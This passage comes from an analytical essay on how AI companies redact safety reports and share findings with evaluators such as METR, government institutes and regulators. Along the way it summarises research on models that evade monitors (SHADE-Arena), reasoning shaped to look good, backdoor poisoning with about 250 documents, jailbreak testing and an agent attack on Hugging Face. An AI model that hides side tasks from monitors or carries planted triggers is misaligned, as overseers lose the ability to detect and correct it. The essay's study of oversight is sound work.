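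There is a decent argument for sanitizing, though, because a visible redaction can itself reveal information. A black bar in a chapter on biological weapons shows an attacker where to look, and the sentences around it may help a competitor guess what is underneath. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic dealt with this by hiding the subject as well as the text. The contents page lists item 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Readers can tell that an appendix is missing but can't judge whether it matters.

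### The running example without its recipe

The team could publish most of its memo about written reasoning. The table shows what a fairly generous company might leave in and how outsiders could use it.

| Content of the memo | Public version | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test design: plant hints and keep 100 cases where the hint changed the answer | Kept | The design, by using it on any model that shows its reasoning |
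| The reasoning mentions the hint in 40 cases after the training step | Kept | The figure, while the model is on sale |
| It did so in 70 cases before the step | Kept | Nothing, without the earlier version of the model |
| Description of the training step | Removed and marked "trade secret" | Nothing |
| The drop disappears when the team trains without the step | Kept | Nothing, without the recipe |
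| A change to the step reverses most of the drop | Claim kept, description of the change removed and marked | Nothing |

The redacted paper still supports the warning that customers need, that this model's written reasoning leaves out a lot. But readers have to take the company's word that one particular training step caused the problem. Because the same redaction weakens the evidence for the explanation but not for the warning, a reviewer who calls a redaction immaterial has to say which claim it is immaterial to.

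The number of cases is worth keeping in a redacted write-up because readers need it to tell a solid result from noise. If we treat the two sets of 100 as separate samples, the standard error of the drop from 70% to 40% is √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 0.067. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is then 17 to 43 percentage points. With only ten cases in each set, the same percentages would be compatible with anything from a rise of 12 points to a fall of 72. A company that published the percentages without the sample size would keep no more of its recipe secret.

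The sanitized version could be a single sentence: "We have found a change to our training that makes our model's written reasoning more informative." This is true and sounds like good news, but nobody reading it would guess that the company's training had caused the problem or that the model on sale still had it.

The four authors get credit for the test and the warning in the redacted paper, but their claim to the explanation is weaker. If another laboratory later describes the step openly, other developers will use that laboratory's paper to fix their own models and will probably cite it.

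The authors could protect themselves by adapting the hash procedure. They would hash each removed passage separately, rather than the whole memo, using a different random string for each, and print the resulting 64 characters in its place. The company could then release the recipe in two years without releasing the remedy, and readers could confirm that the recipe was the original text. An outside reviewer could also confirm publicly that the hashed passage was the one it had read.

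### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Readers can't judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing what was removed, so someone else has to read the full text for them. The best evidence of how well this works comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic has given METR confidential access to several reports assessing the risks of Anthropic's own models.

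METR set out its approach to redactions in October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns Anthropic's argument that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to take actions of their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR used four criteria:

1. **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
2. **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic had given publicly.
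3. **Balance:** whether the removals struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. **Materiality:** whether any removal bore on METR's disagreements with the report's claims.

A redaction can be justified and still fail on balance, because a passage may really be a trade secret but matter so much to the public that the company ought to publish it. The materiality criterion has oddly narrow wording, which leaves out a removed passage that is the main support for a claim METR accepts. In practice METR counted such passages as material anyway.

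The removals were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had got. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that everything removed fell under one or the other. METR thought publishing any of these passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or made things worse. Anthropic had also shown the full text to its own technical staff and asked an internal Stress-Testing Team to comment on the removals (Anthropic, 2025).

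METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. METR thought this was valuable because it gave the public some assurance that the redactions didn't affect the rest of the text. A company's own statement that it has marked every redaction is much weaker evidence, since a company that had made unmarked cuts would presumably say the same.

Only two of the removals were material. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than to train an earlier model. The other described how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both helped METR judge how capable the models were and whether the argument about Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that this information existed and that METR had seen it.

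METR still thought that Anthropic was right to withhold the contents, so a redaction can be both material and justified. Anyone who accepts the argument about Opus 4.1 is partly trusting METR, which in turn trusted Anthropic's compute estimates because it couldn't directly verify them.

The review's most useful discovery was a factual error unrelated to the redactions. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't pushed the model to make its written reasoning look good. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who had only compared the redacted and full drafts would have missed the error because it was in both.

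In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the draft it first received in February. METR (2026) also reviewed a revised draft but recommended the review of the original. Anthropic made five removals, each with a footnote, and gave the same two general reasons for them as before.

Four of the footnotes gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason. METR thought the labels were mostly right, but one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. The fifth footnote gave "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons", which suggests that the passage was partly about protecting Anthropic's own operations. The wording matters because the label is all that most readers will ever know about a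 removed passage. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little downside.

Overall the five passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. What Anthropic told METR in private correspondence seems to have mattered more. METR asked over two dozen questions, and it did not review whether Anthropic should have put the answers in the report. Some of the answers were reassuring, but not all:

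- Anthropic had scanned its training tasks automatically to see whether they rewarded a model for seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had done a basic human check of the unscanned tasks, and this and other information led METR to downgrade its objection from significant to minor.
- Anthropic had reported results from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors elsewhere in the report.
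- The report argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. From what Anthropic had told it about the changes in scale and training, METR thought the differences might well be too large for that.

The draft had no footnote about any of this because the material had never been in it. Readers know about it only because METR wrote about it. METR also had to reword one minor point in its own review to reveal less about the training changes. It disclosed the rewording and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

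By May, the main problem had become evidence that was not in the document. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines an argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions, but the argument relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and readers could see only summaries of these. METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate.

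The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to Anthropic, none of them believed that it met this threshold. METR was able to read the questions, and found that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the published result would have been the same as if they had all put it at 1%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that its purpose was to help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, which METR thought might nudge them towards ruling it out.

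Five of the employees had originally given a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question afterwards. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the chance was below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and that one had not said. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

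METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was not enough to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

Summarising a survey in one sentence is normal, but it has the same effect as sanitizing it, even if nobody meant to hide anything. METR trusted the published evidence least in the section that had no redactions to comment on, so the number of redactions is a bad measure of how open a company has been.

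### A Claude model checks for over-redaction

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (ones that act against their developer's or users' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An independent trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors could have requested an outside review of the report, but did not. Anthropic did have one of its own models review it.

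The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked whether a draft section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. It acknowledged the conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. The first was that one part of the text was more reassuring than the internal record justified, and the second was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. The third was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how well its models were aligned, although it could have published a less detailed version.

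Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth discussing further if there had been more time, but it still left out the incident.

The arrangement has one advantage over an outside review, because the model could search the company's own records for things the draft left out, while METR had to work out which questions to ask. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, gave it its instructions and decided what to publish, and readers can't question it. Twenty-four minutes is also a short time to search a large company's records, even for a model. I would give the criticisms more weight than the praise, since a reviewer biased in Anthropic's favour would be more likely to miss a problem than to invent one.

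This redaction looks worse by METR's criteria than any that METR reviewed. It covers the whole incident, the only reader known to have commented on it thought it highly informative, and a compromise seems to have been available. This is still much weaker than a finding by an independent reviewer, who might have agreed with Anthropic that even an outline would reveal too much.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the redacted passage at section 2.23.1.2, in the part on how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models. He was grateful for the report and found it moderately reassuring, on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst, but he worried that the redacted incident might be worse than the ones in the text. Grossman and Milgrom would predict a similar reaction from a reader who knows that something is missing and can't see why.

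He had reason to be impressed by what Anthropic did include. The company disclosed, for example, that the process for scoring its models during training sometimes accidentally had access to their written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. It gave the percentage of training episodes affected for several models, from 0.2% for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. These figures are about as awkward as the 70 and 40 in the running example, and Anthropic published them without publishing its recipe.

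Marks also can't help with problems that a company has overlooked. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in the February report, and has since changed that report's risk rating from "very low" to "low".

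Corrections to a published document need to be marked, because a company that edits it quietly can make an earlier claim disappear. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists dated changes on its second page. One entry, added three days after publication, clarifies that Anthropic had tested one key component of its monitoring system against attack, not the full system.

### What California and New York allow

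Until recently a company could redact or sanitize its safety documents however it liked. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the full text for five years.

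Embarrassment is not on the list of permitted reasons for redaction. In the running example, the training recipe would easily qualify as a trade secret, but removing the 70 and the 40 would be harder to justify. A company might still argue that any performance figure its competitors lack is commercially valuable, and nobody outside the company has to approve the redaction beforehand. The clause also gives outsiders no right to read the stored text, though California's attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation.

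These rules cover only the documents that SB 53 requires. No law obliges the team to publish a paper on written reasoning, so the company can sanitize that paper freely. The main protection against silent omission is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The attorney general might have a case if the company told the public it relied on written reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour but left out that the reasoning had become much less revealing. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size.

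New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's approach, including the grounds for redaction and the duties to explain redactions and keep the original. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter in one respect, because it would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Officials would then have had the kind of access to every large developer that METR has to those that invite it.

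Neither law requires a company to name the researchers behind a document. Under the five-year rule, a full copy should still exist if the researchers later need to prove what they found, but their employer keeps it.

### Three redactions with scientific credit at stake

Risk reports are mostly company documents, so we can learn little from them about how redaction affects a scientist's reputation. We have to look at research papers instead.

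The most encouraging example is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, an AI security paper posted in March 2024 by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, and colleagues at several institutions. It showed that ordinary paying customers could recover some hidden details of commercial models, including OpenAI's. One was a number describing the internal size of a then widely used version of GPT-3.5. At OpenAI's request, the researchers withheld the number, putting an asterisk in its place in the table and a note explaining why it was missing.

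The paper won a best paper award that summer at ICML, one of the main conferences in machine learning. Omitting the number didn't visibly hurt the authors, because their main claim didn't depend on it. They had published the equivalent figures for two older OpenAI models, and OpenAI had confirmed that their results were correct. That confirmation was convincing because OpenAI would have preferred to keep the figures secret.

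Three days after the paper appeared, Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta of the University of Southern California posted independent work that included an estimate of the withheld number. They got credit for their own paper, but readers didn't treat the estimate as having scooped Carlini's team. The team in the running example couldn't count on the same outcome, because the recipe it left out is the explanation itself, and anyone who published that would be publishing the most important part of the work.

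Biologists came close to a much larger redaction in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, a US government advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

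The journals were willing to consider redaction if responsible scientists who needed the details could still get them. Laboratories that watch for dangerous flu strains, for example, might want to know which mutations to look for. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for keeping the information from spreading further. In February 2012, a group of experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than a redacted version.

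The authors revised their papers, and in March the board reversed its position. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

The redacted papers never appeared, so the case shows more about why redaction is hard to arrange than about how it affects credit. The two groups' priority was never in much doubt. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and the controversy made both groups famous well before anyone could read their methods. But they did lose working time to it. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which lasted about a year. A professor with an established laboratory can absorb such a delay more easily than a doctoral student.

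In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a paper on a botulinum toxin without the toxin's genetic sequence, which authors would normally deposit in a public database. In the paper, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism produced a new type of toxin, which they called type H. It would have been the first new type in about forty years. They also reported that existing antitoxins worked poorly against it, so they and the journal withheld the sequence until a treatment was available. They were open about the omission, and the journal ran a commentary on the decision.

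This precaution was reasonable given what they believed at the time, but it made that belief hard to check. They withheld the sequence because the toxin seemed untreatable, but other scientists needed the sequence or the bacteria to compare the toxin properly with the known types and find out whether it was.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration published the genome in late 2014 and described the toxin as a mosaic of types F and A. In 2015 Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing type A antitoxin neutralised it. The danger that had justified the secrecy was therefore much smaller than it had seemed, but this took about twenty months to become clear in print.

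Barash and Arnon are still credited with finding the strain, and they had a paper in a respected journal throughout the delay. But the claim that made the paper famous turned out to be wrong in its original form, and many researchers now call the toxin F/A or H/A instead of type H.

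## Findings shared with outside evaluators and government institutes

The mistaken claim about the botulinum toxin lasted so long partly because few people could test it. A laboratory under a confidentiality agreement could have obtained the bacteria, tried the existing antitoxins and announced the result without anyone publishing the sequence. Some AI companies now have a similar arrangement with external reviewers, who may publish their judgement without disclosing the evidence.

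Sharing findings with outside evaluators or government institutes usually serves readers better than publishing a redacted paper, because someone outside the company has read the missing passages. The benefit to the researchers is less clear. They contribute to someone else's document, which may not mention them, instead of publishing a redacted paper of their own.

### How METR wrote its Frontier Risk Report

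The best-documented example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May. METR, the non-profit that had reviewed Anthropic's redactions, wanted to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation very hard to stop. METR and the companies worked through these steps:

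1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and told METR how its staff used AI and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose, and could ask METR to redact them or to leave out the company's name.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. This was a notice, not a request for approval, though METR made minor edits in response to comments.

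No company could veto the public report. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, under which METR needed a company's approval before publishing an evaluation. METR decided the conclusions and each company decided how much of its own evidence readers would see, which was a sensible way to divide control of the text.

Until a company approved its non-public facts for publication, it could also withdraw for any reason, and METR would say nothing about it. Four companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth joined and left, because a company that quit looks exactly like one that never took part. This is Dye's problem from the economics of disclosure again. If companies with bad news are the most likely to quit, the published picture is too favorable, and nobody outside METR can say by how much.

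METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that several interesting details supporting its main claims were removed from the report without a note. In the Anthropic reviews, by contrast, METR had valued having every cut marked.

METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. That dependence influenced both the offer of a silent exit and METR's reluctance to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the summary thought the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

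That seems right for a voluntary scheme. But the bias METR describes favours the companies, so readers have reason to discount the reassuring parts of the report somewhat, but hardly any reason to discount the worrying ones.

The summary thanks staff at each company for their work on the process but names none of them. METR also used results from a separate exercise, and it identifies the person who proposed it only as "a staff member at Anthropic". Credit is even harder to claim when METR attributes a fact to an unnamed developer, because the person who discovered it can't take credit without revealing which developer it was.

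METR's own standing seems good. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists a profile in the *New York Times*, generous donations and new researchers from top doctoral programmes. The lawyers' role is also public, since Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that the firm had advised METR on structuring and negotiating the pilot. The people inside the companies who supplied the evidence have no such public record.

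### A judgement without most of its evidence

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied one company, Anthropic, in much more depth, analysing internal data and interviewing employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself explained much of the change.

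METR could share its broadest conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR explains at the top of the report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redacted evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

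Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he argued, plausibly, that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

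An outside reader can stand in for the public fairly well when the withheld evidence is a number, because any competent person would read it the same way. According to METR, though, much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it. Other experts might have reached a different view, but they cannot see the material.

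Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, made a more general version of this objection before the assessment came out. She argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can apply established accounting standards, but AI evaluators are still developing theirs, and other researchers can't help if they see only the verdict.

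In defence of the arrangement, Anthropic controlled the evidence but not METR's conclusions, and METR did publish criticism of the company. METR had seen both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, and judged that the public one understated how much research was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

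The citation METR provides for each document lists METR as the only author, so it doesn't name METR's researchers or the employees they interviewed. Some of those employees may prefer this, since a person who tells an evaluator something awkward about an employer needs protection more than credit. An evaluator that wants honest interviews will therefore tend to leave out names by default, including those of people who would have liked the credit.

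### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.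 OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full texts.

Anthropic announced its terms for independent evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have desks and hardware at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, each with its own rules on publishing. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the two higher levels, they don't need approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can publicly object to them.

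On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets out the main arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with redactions only in narrow categories |
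| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and test results, over four months | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, over six weeks | Its findings on released models only, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions |
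| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of them seem free to talk to employees, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo's assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion with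 an employee who contacts them but isn't on a pre-approved list.

OpenAI's answer was that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought people should be happy that credible evaluators were getting in at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, while also being clear that it hadn't kept its promise. (He is the blogger thezvi, whose reaction to Anthropic's redacted incident came up earlier.)

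Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish something it learned by talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The rule probably prevents some mistakes, because employees can be wrong about their own company. But it also has an unusual effect on credit, because the employee's observation is published as either a statement by OpenAI or a discovery by Apollo.

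An evaluator with the right to publish freely may still hold back in what it writes. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They later changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings, but said that when drafting and redacting the report they took into account the risk that other developers would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

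Anthropic's programme also has weaknesses. The six METR employees in the programme can't share their work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the team can't ask those colleagues whether it has missed something. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for the work, and the two companies already had a commercial partnership, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company while having other significant business with it.

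Helping an evaluator may also be risky for employees. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two organisations investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC story, reports that Korbak and Mikita Balesni believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to talk. Evaluators who depend on conversations with staff would be right to worry about that, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

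The evaluators' own staff have received little personal credit so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has the byline "Apollo Research Team", and Transluce's announcement likewise has only the organization's name. Both are announcements, so the reports may still credit individuals.

However, Apollo and OpenAI also published a joint paper in September 2025 on training models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Its authors include Evgenia Nitishinskaya and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Bronson Schoen of Apollo, who can all cite it for the rest of their careers.

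A joint paper can share the credit because nobody relies on it as an audit. If Apollo listed OpenAI's employees as authors on an assessment, however, readers would stop treating the result as an outside judgement.

### The British and American institutes

Governments have been testing unreleased models for longer than embedded evaluators have. In November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that AI companies had agreed to let governments test new models before release. Nobody published the details, and the companies may never have agreed on exactly what they were promising. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

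Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to co-founder Jack Clark in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. That August, the American institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Microsoft also submits its models to the British institute, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

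The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that by then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The public can read only a small share of the results. In late 2024, the two institutes published joint reports on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. CAISI's best-known report of 2025 was about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them.

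AISI also published findings by combining results from more than 30 models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report describes how long expert testers needed to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological-weapons requests. They needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The comparison is valuable because it shows that safeguards can improve a great deal. But AISI didn't name the models, so the people who built the stronger safeguard can't cite this result as independent evidence that it worked.

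The companies sometimes announce the institutes' findings. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. By combining them with another weakness, an attacker could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The same month, Anthropic described how attacks found by the two institutes had led it to restructure one of its safeguards. Both companies credited the institutes but did not credit the individual testers by name, whereas Apple names the people who report flaws to it.

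Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the May agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified environments. Some of this work will therefore become even harder to see, and a company researcher without a security clearance might be unable to read the government's conclusions about their own model.

Ordinary joint research is again the exception. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI, and that the two would publish joint papers on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute had already published a joint paper in October 2025. They showed that about 250 harmful documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that this number hardly changed between small models and much larger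 ones. The paper's authors include Nicholas Carlini, by then at Anthropic, and Alexandra Souly of AISI.

In July 2025, about forty researchers from AISI, Apollo, several AI companies and elsewhere published another joint paper, which argued that developers should preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning. The two lead authors were Korbak, then at AISI, and Balesni, then at Apollo. Both can show the paper to future employers without OpenAI's permission.

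### Nuclear knowledge that Anthropic isn't allowed to have

In most of these cases, the government wants to learn something the company knows, but with nuclear weapons the government holds the knowledge the company lacks. American law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Anthropic's engineers mostly can't learn what a dangerous answer would contain, so they can't judge on their own whether their model is giving one.

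The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's models in a secret setting in 2024. It then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects like nuclear power and medicine. The agency wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could lawfully read it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, an automatic filter that sorts conversations into the two groups.

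The agency couldn't share its secret test questions, and Anthropic didn't want to share its customers' conversations, so they tested the filter on a few hundred invented prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter had caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms.

These figures are encouraging, but the test was small for a product with so many users. Suppose 150 of the prompts were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance (0.98^150) of raising no false alarms on those prompts. The test could therefore only just rule out a 2% rate, which would mean 20,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic did find false alarms in real use, when events in the Middle East led many people to ask innocent questions about nuclear weapons. It added a second step that looks at related conversations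 together.

Secrecy is easy to justify here, because the list of signs might help someone get past the filter and few people would want the NNSA to publish its test questions. Anthropic said it would share the general approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other companies could build similar filters. In its announcement, Anthropic credited the NNSA and the national laboratories but didn't name the engineers who built the filter. The government's specialists are worse off, since they may have done the most original thinking and can't describe it to anyone without a clearance.

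### Reports that European law requires

METR, AISI and CAISI all depend on companies agreeing to give them access. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a standard way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

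A company that signs the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. It can sometimes take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report. In the Model Report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, describe its tests and safeguards, and include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It may redact this copy only if national security law requires it. In many cases it must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and pass on what they report.

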